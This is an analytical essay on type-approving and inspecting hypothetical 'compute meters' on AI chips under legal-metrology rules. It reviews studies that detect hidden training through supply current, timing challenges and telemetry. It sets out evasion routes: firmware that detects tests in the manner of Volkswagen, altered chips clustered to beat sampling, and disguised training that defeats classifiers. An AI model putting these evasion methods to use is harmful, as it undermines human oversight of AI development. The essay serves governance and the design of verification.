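The OIML expects the manufacturer to document every legally relevant software module, every command with its effects, and every parameter that needs protection. The file also includes the following:

- a diagram of the hardware and a description of the operating system's security
- the accuracy of the algorithms, including rounding
- the menus, the operating manual and the way to display the software's identification
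- the format of stored and transmitted data
- the faults that the software can detect, and how it detects them
- instructions for reading the event log

The manufacturer must also attest that the instrument has no hidden commands, functions or backdoors, and may have to supply the source code at the raised risk level.

The examiner first checks that this file is correct and complete. WELMEC's *Examples of Software Examination* (2026) recommends that the manufacturer include a table of every protected asset against every route of attack. The instrument in WELMEC's simplest mock examination has five kinds of asset, so with the 13 general routes the table has up to 65 cells, and each cell that applies needs a protection. WELMEC considers four ways to protect this instrument against misuse through its keypad. A password prevents only accidental changes, and restricted user permissions need an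 operating system, which this instrument lacks. The manufacturer therefore uses a command interpreter for most assets and an event log for the parameters that users may change.

For a compute meter, the file would also need to include the table of operations per instruction, a list of the supported number formats and a description of the counting circuit. The circuit description would be new to most examiners, because the OIML asks for only an overview of the hardware.

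### Six ways to examine software

The OIML points out that nobody can measure the correctness of software the way a laboratory measures a meter's error. Its guidance instead offers six methods and two levels of examination, normal and extended.

| Method | What the examiner does | When the OIML suggests it |
|---|---|---|
| Document analysis | Judges the design from the manufacturer's description | Always |
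| Functional tests of the measurement | Compares readings with a reference under various conditions | Both levels, to check calculations |
| Functional tests of the software | Tries the keys and menus, attempts to change protected parameters, alters stored data | Both levels, for most other requirements |
| Data-flow analysis | Follows the raw sensor data through the source code to the display | Extended level, mainly to check software separation |
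| Code inspection | Reads the source code statement by statement | Extended level, normally as a spot check |
| Module testing | Feeds one module known inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones | Extended level, in exceptional cases |

The first three methods need no special skills, according to the OIML, while the others need the source code and someone who can read it. The committee for each category of instrument chooses the level separately for each requirement and must justify choosing the extended level. Permitted reasons include a high risk of fraud and the need for each unit to conform closely to the approved type.

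An examiner can use functional tests to try every documented command, but the OIML concedes that trying commands at random will not generally reveal undocumented ones. At the normal level, the examiner relies on the manufacturer's documents to list every command. At the extended level, the examiner can check whether that list is complete by using data-flow analysis to find every place in the code where a command enters.

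A compute meter used to enforce a threshold would need the extended level for almost everything. Even that might not be enough, because the OIML suggests the same two methods, document analysis and functional tests, at both levels for "evidence and prevention of intervention", which covers seals and event logs. A committee for compute meters should add code inspection for that requirement.

A compute meter that inferred operations from a chip's power use might rely on a neural network. If the network continued to adapt in service, the examiner could test only a snapshot of it, and the manufacturer would have to describe the training process and data.

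### Accuracy tests, disturbance tests and the certificate

To test an electricity meter's accuracy, a laboratory compares it with a more accurate reference at different currents, power factors and temperatures. The bench usually applies the voltage and the current in separate circuits, so the meter can register kilowatts without the bench having to supply or dissipate that much power. The test can be slow at low power because a typical meter flashes only once per watt-hour. At 100 watts, it takes ten hours to produce the 1,000 flashes needed for a resolution of 0.1%. Laboratories can save time by measuring the interval between flashes.

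The disturbance tests include voltage dips, surges, fast bursts on the supply line and radio waves. CESI's *Specifics for the new versions of the EN IEC product standards* (2022) describes radio tests at frequencies up to 6 GHz and a test with a strong magnet, which a customer might hold against a meter to slow it down. In the durability test, the meter runs for 1,000 hours at 110% of its voltage and at its maximum current and temperature, so a laboratory that follows these standards needs at least six weeks for the examination.

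If the design passes the examination, the notified body issues a certificate that defines what the manufacturer may sell. The certificate lists the type's metrological characteristics, seals and all approved software versions, and explains how an inspector can check them on a meter in use. It is valid for ten years and renewable for ten more. The manufacturer must report any modification that might affect conformity, and the notified body must approve it in an addition to the certificate. The notified body must also keep up with the state of the art and decide whether new knowledge calls for further investigation of a type it has already approved.

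### Approved meters that misread household currents

Around 2015, some Dutch consumers complained that their bills had risen after the utility replaced their rotating-disc meters with electronic ones. The university researchers Frank Leferink, Cees Keyer and Anton Melentjev tested such meters and published the results in IEEE Electromagnetic Compatibility Magazine (2016). In their larger set of experiments, they connected nine electronic meters and one rotating-disc meter in series, so that the same current passed through all ten, and ran each test for at least a week. The lamps in the table were 30 compact fluorescent lamps and 20 LEDs, and the angle is the part of each 180° half-wave that the dimmer cut off.

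| Load | Deviation from the rotating-disc meter |
|---|---|
| 1,800-watt heater | under 3% |
| 50 lamps, no dimmer | under 3% |
| 50 lamps, dimmer at 90° | −28% to +64% |
| The same, with a coil that slows the rise of the current | under 3% |
| 50 lamps, dimmer at 135° | −32% to +582% |

Five of the nine meters read far too high and two read about 30% too low. The five that read high all measured current with a Rogowski coil, a sensor whose output depends on how fast the current changes. The meter's electronics add up this output over time to recover the current. When a dimmer switches the current on abruptly, the coil produces a sharp spike, which probably overloads the electronics.

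A rotating-disc meter is not a laboratory standard, but VSL, the Dutch national metrology institute, confirmed the findings with traceable equipment. All the faulty meters had passed inspection under the MID, according to *Electromagnetic Interference on Static Electricity Meters*, a project page from EURAMET, Europe's association of metrology institutes. According to MeterEMI (2020), the European research project that investigated the problem, examiners had missed it because laboratories tested meters with smooth currents, adding interference at one frequency at a time. This method checks how a meter responds to each frequency, but it never produces the steep edges that overload the electronics.

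It was the second gap of this kind within a few years. NMi (2021), a Dutch testing company, says the European standards body had added tests between 2 and 150 kHz in 2012, after it became clear that the meter standards did not cover that range. A customer with a faulty meter also could not easily prove the fault, because the laboratory that rechecked disputed meters used a smooth current too, and the customer had to pay if the meter passed.

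The University of Twente said that at least 750,000 Dutch households might have inaccurate meters. The industry rejected the study. ESMIG, the European smart-metering association, argued that the interference grossly exceeded EU emission limits and would not occur in any normal household, according to BEAMA's *Do EMC disturbances affect Smart Meters?* (2017). ZVEI, which represents the German electrical industry, objected in *Messgenauigkeit Smart Meter* that nobody in practice runs 50 non-dimmable lamps from one dimmer. The Dutch grid operators made a similar point in Netbeheer Nederland's *Slimme energiemeters in huis correct en nauwkeurig* (2023). The university replied that it had avoided exceptional conditions, since an average household has 47 lamps.

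In *EMC Testing of Electricity Meters Using Real-World and Artificial Current Waveforms*, van den Brom, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2021) concede the critics' point that a dimmer with non-dimmable lamps is "rather extreme and hypothetical". But they also recorded currents from ordinary appliances and at real sites, including homes with solar panels and car chargers, and replayed a selection to 16 meters from six countries. Some currents recorded on site caused errors of several hundred per cent, even in meters that passed the existing standards.

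MeterEMI's *smart meters running backwards* (2021) describes a Dutch household that installed a remote-controlled switch behind its television. Whenever the television was on, the meter showed much lower consumption and sometimes a negative reading, although the house had no solar panels or other generator.

The standards have changed slowly. Hartman and van den Brom (2023) report that researchers had tested more than 70 meters, that Dutch rules now require new meters to work correctly with all the test waveforms, and that a European task force was choosing waveforms for the common standard. A later proposal listed by BSI, the British standards body, would add one waveform based on the MeterEMI research. It refers to a 2024 amendment, so it came about eight years or more after the Twente paper. NMi's *Harmonised Standards for Electricity Meters* explains that old certificates remain valid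 until they expire, even after a standard changes. A manufacturer with a recent certificate may therefore be able to sell an unmodified design for most of a decade without putting it through the new test.

### Cars that detected the test

The Twente meters failed because nobody had thought of the right test, but a manufacturer can also cheat on the right test, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. Regulators measured a car's exhaust in a laboratory, with the car on rollers and a driver following a published schedule of speeds. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University reported that they had fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and driven them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides and another 5 to 20 times, although both met the limit in the laboratory.

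In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) accused Volkswagen of using a "defeat device", which US law already prohibited. The engine software detected tests from the steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It switched the emission controls fully on during a test and reduced them on the road, where emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit. Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million cars worldwide had such software.

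Like the altered fuel dispensers in Los Angeles, Volkswagen's cars passed a test that the cheaters knew in advance. Software can cheat in this way whenever it can distinguish a test from ordinary use, and a more accurate test or a longer published list of tests would not prevent it.

Regulators responded by making tests less predictable. Within days, the EPA told manufacturers that it might test cars under any conditions that could reasonably occur in normal driving. The European Union had been preparing a road test with portable instruments since before the scandal, and it required new car types to pass the test from September 2017. At first, cars could emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road. Manufacturers must also disclose the conditions under which their software changes the emission controls. Since 2020, the European Commission has been able to test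 cars already on the market and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per vehicle.

### Reference workloads for a compute meter

A laboratory testing a compute meter has an advantage over one testing an electricity meter, because it can calculate the true value exactly. For example, multiplying two 8,192 × 8,192 matrices takes 2 × 8,192³ operations, which is exactly 2^40, or about 1.1 × 10^12.

The examiner must also make sure that the chip performs this number of operations. A program that uses the manufacturer's matrix library might change the count by padding the matrices or using a shortcut such as Strassen's method, so the examiner should write the program in the chip's own instructions. On an H100, the largest 16-bit matrix instruction multiplies a 64 × 16 matrix by a 16 × 256 matrix, which takes 524,288 operations. The whole multiplication needs exactly 2,097,152 such instructions. Repeating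 it a million times would take about 46 minutes at 40% of the chip's peak speed, and the meter should then show 1.0995 × 10^18 operations. A reading of 1.0885 × 10^18 would be 1% low.

The examiner would then change one condition at a time, as with an electricity meter, and afterwards several together.

| Condition | Settings | Fault that the test could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Every supported format, and programs that switch between them | A wrong entry in the table of operations per instruction |
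| Clock speed | Lowest, typical and highest, with sudden changes | A meter that estimates from time instead of counting |
| Load | 5% to 100%, short bursts, two programs sharing the chip | Counts lost when the chip wakes or changes program |
| Matrix shape | Multiples of the block size, awkward sizes, very small sizes | Padding that the meter does not count as the law defines it |
| Input data | Random numbers, all zeros, zeros in a fixed pattern | Operations that the chip skips but the meter counts |
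| Interruptions | Crashes, resets, power cuts, firmware updates | Operations missing from the total |

Five formats, three clock speeds, four loads and ten shapes give 600 combinations. At five minutes each, they would take 50 hours on one chip, or five hours on ten.

Short test runs would miss some faults. A 48-bit counter of clock cycles returns to zero after about 43 hours at 1,830 MHz, so firmware that mishandled the reset could pass all 600 tests and then fail to count most of a month's computation. A run of 1,000 hours, as in the durability test for electricity meters, would reveal the error.

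The Twente experiments suggest that the examiner should also test compute meters on realistic loads. A steady series of large multiplications, like a smooth current in a test of electricity meters, is easy to specify but unlike much of the real load. In real training, chips work in bursts, wait for one another, mix number formats and restart after failures. The examiner should therefore record the work of chips in several real training runs and replay it on the specimens, as van den Brom and colleagues did with household currents. To obtain the reference value, the examiner would log the dimensions and format of every multiplication and add up the operations. This count has to be independent of the training software, because Nvidia's researchers found errors in the figures from such software.

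### Programs that the manufacturer has not seen

The Volkswagen case could easily recur in a compute meter. Firmware might detect a laboratory test from a server running alone, matrices with round dimensions or an active profiling tool. Chip companies have already made software that responds to particular programs. In 2003 the benchmark company Futuremark reported that Nvidia's graphics driver detected its test and reduced the chip's work. The two companies later agreed to call this an application-specific optimisation rather than a cheat.

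An approval body could publish the general rules for its test programs, such as the formats and the range of matrix sizes, but generate the programs at random only after the manufacturer had submitted its final firmware. The manufacturer would know what the meter had to handle, but not which programs would be used to test it. If the firmware undercounted on 2% of the programs that the rules allow, a random set of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one that it undercounted. The body could give the manufacturer a hash of the programs before the tests and reveal the programs after them, to show that it had not chosen them to suit a result.

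Testing with random programs would not expose firmware that undercounts only when more than 1,000 chips are connected, because few laboratories could assemble such a cluster. To find such a rule, the examiner needs to see the code. The best method would be data-flow analysis, tracing the reported total back to everything that can influence it. In a Volkswagen car, the same analysis would have led from the exhaust treatment back to the steering wheel, which should not affect it. In a compute meter, the total should depend on the signals from the matrix circuits and the table of operations per instruction. If the code that calculates it also reads the network traffic, the running time or the name of the program, the manufacturer should have to explain why.

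This is another argument for a small metering block with its own firmware. An engine controller needs the car's speed for many legitimate purposes, so regulators could not simply withhold it. A metering block needs little information about what else the chip is doing, and withholding that information would make it much harder for the block to detect a test.

The examiner would need the firmware's source code and the circuit description, the code from which engineers produce a chip's layout. The examiner could compile the source code and check that the result has the same hash as the firmware on the specimens. The examiner could also run the circuit description in a simulator with chosen inputs, which is the hardware version of the OIML's module testing. Neither step would prove that the factory had built the circuit as described.

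### Secrets, examiners and short-lived chips

Chipmakers guard their circuit descriptions closely. Under the MID, a notified body may generally release its evaluation report only with the manufacturer's agreement, but the European Commission and every member state may ask for a copy of the technical documentation. A chipmaker might accept that access for a small metering block but refuse it for the whole accelerator. The examiner could read the most sensitive files at the chipmaker's offices, since the MID lets the examiner and the manufacturer agree on where the examination takes place.

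Too much secrecy, however, makes faults harder to investigate. The Twente researchers could not get documentation from the meters' manufacturers, so they had to buy meters abroad and break their seals to find out which sensors they contained. If outsiders could not buy or study compute meters, a similar fault might go unexplained for years.

Finding qualified examiners would be harder. Module H1 requires at least one member of the audit team to have experience assessing the relevant kind of instrument and its technology. Nobody has this experience with compute meters. People who understand accelerators mostly work for the companies that design or use them, and notified bodies would have to compete for them on salary. Laboratories that evaluate the security of smart-card chips may be the best place to start, because their staff already examine circuits and firmware for weaknesses. The staff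 would still have to learn how AI software uses a chip.

Chips also change faster than meters. Nvidia aims to release a new generation of AI chips every year, while a MID certificate is valid for ten years. If an examination took a year from the first specimen, each design would receive its certificate about when its successor went on sale. Developers would then have to choose between approved chips and the fastest ones, and most would press the authorities for an exemption.

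The examination could start before the factory makes the first chip, when corrections are still cheap, because Module B allows a notified body to assess a design from documents, including the circuit description. Only the tests on specimens would then remain. The manufacturer could also reuse the same metering block in several generations of accelerator. NMi says that when a manufacturer modifies an approved electricity meter, the assessment focuses on what has changed, and a software change does not require new interference tests unless it affects them. For a new accelerator with an old metering block, the examiner would mainly have to check the new table of operations per instruction and the block's connections to the new matrix circuits, then repeat the reference workloads.

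Reusing a block for years would also spread any mistake in it. If someone found after five generations that the block failed to count operations in a certain format, millions of approved chips would have the same fault. Designers should therefore leave enough of the calculation in firmware to allow a correction, even though this gives an attacker more to tamper with.

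## Checking individual units and meters in use

A certificate covers a design, and the examiner may have tested only a few specimens of it. The factory may then make a million meters, and any of them could have a faulty component, an old software version or the wrong calibration factor. Legal metrology therefore has further checks for individual instruments, some before sale and others during use.

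### From the approved type to the single meter

Under module D, the manufacturer tests its own meters and a notified body supervises its quality system. The manufacturer documents which tests it runs before, during and after manufacture, how often it runs them, and how it records calibration data and staff qualifications. The notified body visits the factory before approving the system and audits it periodically afterwards. The European Union also allows the body to visit unannounced and test meters during these visits. A manufacturer that wants to change the system must tell the notified body, which decides whether to reassess the system.

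Chipmakers already test their chips electrically before selling them, so module D would suit them. They could add a short reference workload and compare the meter's reading with the known number of operations. In one second, an H100 at 40% of its peak speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations, enough to show whether the counter works and the multiplier is right. Access would be harder to arrange, because the notified body needs to enter the manufacturing, testing and storage sites. Nvidia, for example, designs its chips but pays TSMC to make them, mainly in Taiwan.

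Under module F, the notified body itself tests either every meter or a random sample from each batch. WELMEC's *Guide for generating sampling plans for statistical verification* (2018) names electronic electricity meters as a typical case for sampling. A sampling plan specifies the sample size and the number of failures allowed. Under the plan 200–3, the notified body tests 200 meters and accepts the batch if at most three fail.

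For such plans, Module F sets a 95% probability of acceptance "with a non-conformity of less than 1%" and a 5% probability "with a non-conformity of less than 7%". Non-conformity is the share of faulty meters in the batch. The intention is evidently that good batches usually pass and bad ones usually fail, but the wording allows two readings.

Under WELMEC's reading, a batch may have a 95% chance of passing only if fewer than 1% of its meters are faulty. A batch with exactly 1% faulty meters must therefore have a lower chance, with no minimum. Klauenberg, Müller and Elster (2021), in *Hypothesis-based acceptance sampling for modules F and F1 of the European Measuring Instruments Directive*, propose instead that a batch with 1% or less must have at least a 95% chance of passing. Under both readings, a batch with 7% faulty meters may have at most a 5% chance.

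The table compares two of WELMEC's plans, 50–0 and 200–3, with 109–3, the plan that Klauenberg and colleagues calculate for very large batches. The probabilities apply when the batch is much larger than the sample.

| Plan | Intended batch size | Chance of passing, 1% faulty | Chance of passing, 7% faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–0 | 50 or more | 61% | 2.7% |
| 200–3 | 3,201 to 10,000 | 86% | 0.03% |
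| 109–3 | very large | 98% | 4.9% |

Under the 50–0 plan, a manufacturer whose batches contain 1% faulty meters would have about 40% of those batches rejected. WELMEC acknowledges this and recommends the plan only for manufacturers with very few faults.

Klauenberg and colleagues object that WELMEC's reading gives manufacturers no protection against the rejection of good batches. Their own reading is an ordinary hypothesis test, which limits the probability of accepting a bad batch and of rejecting a good one to 5% each. It also works for small batches. WELMEC requires a sampling plan's curve of acceptance probabilities to lie to the left of two points, at 1% and 7% faulty meters. But a batch of 258 meters can contain two or three faulty ones, not 2.58, so the curve is really a row of separate points and the condition becomes ambiguous. Even testing every meter, which leaves no sampling error,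 does not generally satisfy it.

These arguments are convincing as statistics, but the change would give buyers less protection. Under 109–3, a batch with about 1.25% faulty meters still has a 95% chance of passing, which WELMEC's reading rules out.

For compute meters, the kind of fault matters more than the choice between these sampling plans. If 7% of the meters in a cluster read 2% low, the cluster's total is 0.14% low, but if those meters record nothing, the total is 7% low. A one-second test of every chip would find meters that record nothing, so a chipmaker would have little reason to rely on sampling to detect them.

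### Meters in service

National law usually requires further tests once a meter is in use. In Germany, the general interval between tests is two years, which applies to fuel dispensers and most shop scales. The interval for electronic electricity meters is eight years. Removing every household meter for testing would be expensive, so a utility may test a random sample of meters of the same type and age. If the sample passes, the whole group may stay in service for a further period.

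Under OIML guidance, an inspector in the field should confirm that the certificate is valid and that the instrument matches it, then examine the seals, the software identification and the event log. The inspector can check the settings by taking a measurement and comparing it with a reference. The inspector should also look for anything attached to the inputs or outputs that could improperly influence the instrument.

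Checking at fixed intervals makes less sense for a digital counter, which does not wear out, and a developer might retire an AI chip before an eight-year interval ended. A better rule would be to check compute meters shortly before and after a large training run, since the readings at those times determine the model's total compute.

Market surveillance mainly targets manufacturers and sellers. Authorities look for instruments with missing or false marks and test products against their certificates. A 2019 EU regulation allows them to buy products under a cover identity and reverse-engineer them. This power would be useful for AI chips because the manufacturer could not choose which chips the authority examined. A laboratory could open a few and compare their circuits with the approved description. The examination would destroy those chips, but a handful would be enough to reveal a backdoor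 in the design.

### When the faults are deliberate

Suppose a developer has altered the meters of 100 chips in a cluster of 10,000. Each chip that an inspector picks at random has a 99% chance of having an unaltered meter. An inspector who examines 60 chips therefore has a 55% chance (0.99^60) of missing all the altered meters, and a 45% chance of finding at least one. Examining 300 chips raises the chance of finding at least one to about 95%.

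The right sample size depends on how large an undercount matters. A sample of 60 was enough to detect the 500 disabled counters considered earlier, which would lower the total by 5%. To detect a reduction of 0.1%, or ten disabled counters, an inspector would have to examine about 2,600 chips.

A sampling plan designed for module F would be unsuitable for detecting tampering. Under the 200–3 plan, the notified body accepts a batch with three failures because some faults are normal in any factory. But a deliberately altered meter shows that somebody is cheating, and may mean that other meters have been altered too. Inspectors looking for tampering should therefore allow no failures and investigate further if they find one altered meter.

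Quality sampling also assumes that nobody arranges the faults to avoid detection. WELMEC advises notified bodies to establish first whether a batch is homogeneous, but a developer can deliberately make it uneven. With eight chips to a server, the developer could fit the 100 altered chips into 13 of the cluster's 1,250 servers. If an inspector saved time by choosing 38 servers at random and examining all 304 chips in them, the chance of finding an altered chip would be about 33%, although the sample is slightly larger than the one that gave 95%.

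If the developer knows in advance which chips the inspector will examine, it can alter only the others, and the inspector will find none of the altered chips however large the sample. *open telemetry as a first metrological layer*, a LessWrong essay, makes a similar point about Galmon, a volunteer network that monitors Europe's Galileo navigation satellites. Nobody was trying to fool those volunteers, but an AI developer might try to fool an inspector.

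The calculation becomes valid again if the authority draws individual serial numbers at random, because each altered chip then has the same chance of being sampled, wherever the developer has put it. The authority should draw the sample only after the developer has submitted a complete list of its chips with their signed readings. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* applies the same principle to records of AI work, which are sampled at random after the operator has committed to them. The developer should also have only minutes to present the selected chips, because with a day's notice it could replace them.

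Random selection does not help an inspector recognise an altered chip. If the examination detects only half of the altered chips, an inspector who samples 300 has a 78% chance of finding one, and would need to sample about 600 for a 95% chance. Random selection also cannot find chips that are missing from the list, so the authority would need sales records or a chip register to find those.

### Remote verification

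Visiting a data centre takes time, and the meter could send much of the information an inspector checks. The OIML describes how an authority can, where national law permits, verify an instrument over a network. The authority's computer sends commands through a secure connection, the instrument runs the checks internally, and the computer compares the results with reference values and logs them.

The authority first has to know which meter it is communicating with. In the OIML's example, the authority sends the meter a random number, the meter signs it with its private key, and the authority checks the signature with that meter's public key.

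The authority then checks the software by sending another random challenge, and the meter calculates a checksum of its program combined with that challenge. The authority knows the approved program, so it can tell whether the answer is correct. When the meter sends a checksum or hash directly for comparison, it must calculate the value immediately beforehand, because an old value would show only which software the meter contained earlier.

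The meter sends the authority its event log, settings and software identification. The authority checks the log first to make sure that the correct software is sending the other values. It can then compare each value with the certificate or with the results of an earlier verification. The meter stores the outcome, including at least the date and an identifier for the authority, in a record that only the remote verification software can write. None of these steps may affect a measurement in progress.

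An authority can test the accuracy of some instruments remotely. The OIML's examples are a scale that weighs a built-in weight and a processing unit that receives simulated sensor data. A compute meter could be tested the same way with a reference workload, since the authority would know how many operations the chip should perform.

In a training cluster, the timing of these workloads would matter, because a five-minute test of one chip could hold up all the others. Testing 10,000 chips one after another would take 35 days, while testing them all at once would take five minutes, or about 0.01% of a month. The authority could therefore test every chip remotely, perhaps while the training program was restarting, and use random sampling only for physical inspections.

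Remote verification cannot fully replace those inspections. The OIML accepts it as complete only if the authority can check every requirement remotely, including the condition of physical seals. A rigged meter might keep a copy of the approved program to answer challenges while it counted with a different one. Attestation hardware can prevent this if it checks the code that is actually running. A meter could also be rigged to count correctly only during the reference workload, just as Volkswagen's cars met the emission limits only during tests.

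### Watching the supply current

An electricity company can compare the total of its customers' meters with the reading of a meter at the local transformer. If the customers' total is much lower, somebody may be stealing power. An authority could similarly check a compute meter against other evidence of the chip's work, and three studies from 2026 tested ways to do so.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) measures the current in the power supply of one Nvidia H200 with a Rogowski coil, the type of sensor in the Dutch meters that read too high. The operator declares what work the chip will do, and the inspector records the current while the chip does it. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of three declared activities: idling, reading prompts and generating text. The model scores each five-second stretch of current by how much it differs from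 these recordings. The monitor raises an alarm if three out of five consecutive scores exceed a threshold.

Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current. On the day set aside for testing, the monitor detected all 188 episodes of hidden training that Kimpson scored, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

That false-alarm rate is too uncertain to plan inspections around. The chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and generated text for only about half an hour. There were no false alarms in that half hour, but that is too short to rule out a true rate as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean more than 1,100 an hour in a cluster of 10,000 chips.

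The method depends on its reference recordings as a scale depends on its test weights. If the recordings leave out a declared activity, the monitor raises alarms almost constantly during that activity, so the inspector notices the omission. Contaminated recordings are more dangerous because the monitor may miss hidden training. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the monitor with known training. The test work should closely resemble the declared work, since an unrealistically easy test could fail to reveal the problem.

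The recordings must also cover several days. In one check, a reference recorded in a single session wrongly flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days. All the experiments used one chip and a model with 168 million parameters, tiny by current standards, and the simulated operator did not adapt its methods to the monitor. An authority would need tests on many chips running many different models before it could rely on this method.

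### Timing and memory challenges

In *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026) assume that neither the server nor the chip's firmware can be trusted. They give the chip tasks and measure how long it takes to return correct answers. If other work is using the same circuits or memory, the answers should arrive late.

They tested four kinds of task. One is a search for a number whose hash meets a given condition, which keeps many of the chip's circuits busy at once. Another is a long calculation whose steps the chip must do in order, so its duration is more predictable. A third uses matrix multiplications to occupy the circuits that do most AI work. Running a language model on the same chip slowed the answers in each case.

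The fourth task tests memory. The researchers filled 60 GB of an H100's memory with random data, which the operator cannot compress. At random moments, up to two minutes apart, the chip receives a new random number and must calculate a hash from that number and the stored data. If the operator has moved the data to the server's slower memory to make room for something else, the answer takes longer. The added delay was more than 350 milliseconds, far larger than the normal variation.

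The first three tasks run continuously, so they use power and slow down legitimate work. The memory test has almost no effect on power or speed, but it fills three quarters of the memory on an 80 GB chip, so it would suit chips a developer has declared idle much better than chips in an approved training run.

Monfared and colleagues did not measure how often their tests would raise false alarms or miss hidden work, and they leave the choice of thresholds to future research. A late answer also does not show what else the chip was doing. Where they describe the purpose of the competing programs, these were language models in ordinary use, so the experiments do not show that the tests can distinguish training from serving users.

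### Classifying telemetry

Nvidia's standard management software already reports a chip's utilization, memory use, power draw and temperature. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) took nine such readings once a second and used them to train a classifier to decide whether the chip was training a model. Collecting the readings does not noticeably slow the chip, and they contain no model parameters or training data.

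The data came from 1,404 runs on nine types of Nvidia chip, about 117 chip-hours in total. The runs included training, ordinary use of AI models, scientific computing, video processing and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier correctly identified 98.2% of the 30-second stretches it assessed. When the researchers trained it on eight chip types and tested it on the ninth, it still classified at least 99.4% of undisguised work correctly.

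Over five rounds, they also tried to disguise training and then improved the classifier. It usually detected training disguised in ways it had not seen before, especially when the training used several chips. Its detection rate fell below half against the most difficult disguises.

The false-positive rate was 3.06%, which is a problem if hidden training is rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 chips are secretly training and the rest are serving users. In one 30-second period, the classifier would correctly flag about 99 chips and wrongly flag about 303, so about a quarter of the flagged chips would be training. An authority could wait for repeated flags, but that would help less if the same legitimate programs kept triggering false flags.

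This check is also less independent than a current sensor that the inspector controls. An operator who could falsify the compute meter through the chip's firmware or the server's software might be able to falsify these readings too. Rahman and Tajdari therefore say their results hold only if the readings are tamper-resistant, the channel to the inspector is signed and the monitoring software itself is protected.

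### Recognising a workload and measuring an amount

A classifier can correctly recognise training without measuring how much took place. Kimpson's monitor detects undeclared work on the chip but does not identify it as training, and non-AI programs scored about as high as training. None of the three methods produces a count of operations that an examiner could compare with a reference value, so none could have an accuracy class as a compute meter.

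Recognition could still help identify the training operations, which a compute meter cannot do. An authority could combine the two by adding up only the operations performed while the classifier detected training.

Suppose the meters in a data centre show 1.2 × 10^25 operations, of which 2.4 × 10^24 were training and the rest served users. If the classifier detected 98.9% of the training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work, the authority would attribute about 2.7 × 10^24 operations to training, 11% too many. That error is within the 30% margin the European Commission allows for estimates, but the calculation assumes that the developer has not disguised any training. Successful disguise could make the result much too low, so the authority could not treat the combined figure from the meters and classifier as a legal measurement.

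An ordinary electricity meter is a better source for the amount of computation, but it can only give an upper limit. A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at their full 700 watts uses 840 MWh in five days. At their peak 8-bit speed, the chips could perform about 8.6 × 10^24 operations in that time, below the EU threshold of 10^25. A developer whose chips used no more energy than that on a model could therefore show, without a compute meter, that the model was probably under the threshold. The authority would need to add a margin, because chips can perform more operations per unit of energy at lower clock speeds. It would also need to know that the developer had not trained the model anywhere else.

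## Bringing a new kind of meter under the law

No notified body could certify a compute meter today, because the MID has no category for one. Lawmakers would first have to define the quantity to be measured and set error limits, experts would have to agree on the tests, and governments would have to find organisations able to run them. Three cases give an idea of how long this takes and where it can stall: electricity for cars, the distance of ride-hailing trips, and telephone and data use.

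### Electric-vehicle charging

A charging station sells electricity, just as a household meter measures it, but the customer drives away after the sale. The bill may arrive weeks later, when the driver can no longer check the meter, and may come from a company that does not own the station.

Germany's solution was the signed meter value. When charging starts and ends, the station records the energy reading, the time and an identifier for the customer, and signs the record with a private key. The customer can later check the signature with free software and the public key shown on the station. Germany's current measurement act took effect in January 2015, but the authorities tolerated fast chargers without approved metering until the end of March 2019 because manufacturers had no suitable direct-current meters to install.

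The OIML published a guide to charging stations, G 22, in 2022. Its guides are only informative, so European countries kept their own rules until the EU amended the Measuring Instruments Directive (MID). The amendment was proposed in November 2024, according to *Måleinstrumentdirektivet* by the Norwegian legislative tracker Europalov. Political opposition caused little of the delay, since the vote was 594 to 25, according to the European Parliament's *Amending the Measuring Instruments Directive* (2026). The Official Journal published the amendment on 20 March 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Directive (EU) 2026/706 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and it entered into force 20 days later.

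| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 29 November 2024 | The European Commission proposes the amendment |
| 18 November 2025 | Parliament and member states reach a compromise |
| 9 April 2026 | The amendment enters into force |
| 9 April 2028 | Deadline for member states to adopt national laws |
| 9 October 2028 | Member states start to apply the new rules |
| 9 April 2030 | Manufacturers can no longer market new chargers that meet only national rules |
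| 9 April 2038 | The last certificates issued under the old rules expire |

At the end of 2026, the new rules are in force but do not yet bind manufacturers. Almost four years will have passed between the proposal and the first day the rules apply, even though methods for measuring the quantity already existed in legal metrology. A compute meter would also need a definition of the quantity it measures, which could take much longer.

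The final text, *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council amending Directive 2014/32/EU* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), sets the error limits at the transfer point, where the cable meets the car. If the meter is inside the station and the cable loses 1% of the energy as heat, an uncorrected reading charges the driver for about 1% too much, equal to the whole base error limit for class B. The cable therefore becomes part of the legal instrument. The manufacturer must either seal it permanently or list compatible replacements, each with its own marking and seal.

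The EU lets the customer read a meter's result on a phone that takes no part in the measurement. The result must be traceable to the controlled instrument, and any tampering must leave evidence. A signed metering block on a chip would work in much the same way.

A station can also contain an ordinary electricity meter that already has a certificate. The examiner must take that certificate into account and, if the meter is accurate enough, can skip six of the eleven tests for outside influences other than temperature. A similar rule would help chipmakers reuse an approved metering block in new accelerators.

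### Ride-hailing trips measured on phones

A taximeter usually measures distance from the turning of the car's wheels. A ride-hailing company measures it with satellite positioning on the driver's phone, and its servers calculate the fare. Nobody can seal these phones, which belong to the drivers and run many other programs.

In October 2015, a national working group discussed California's proposal for a separate code, according to NIST's *USNWG on Taximeters October 20-21, 2015* (2015). California intended it as a tentative code that officials could try out and later develop into a permanent one. The National Conference on Weights and Measures adopted it in July 2017. According to NIST's web page *Taximeters* (2014, updated November 2019), the working group had by then been "somewhat inactive for a period".

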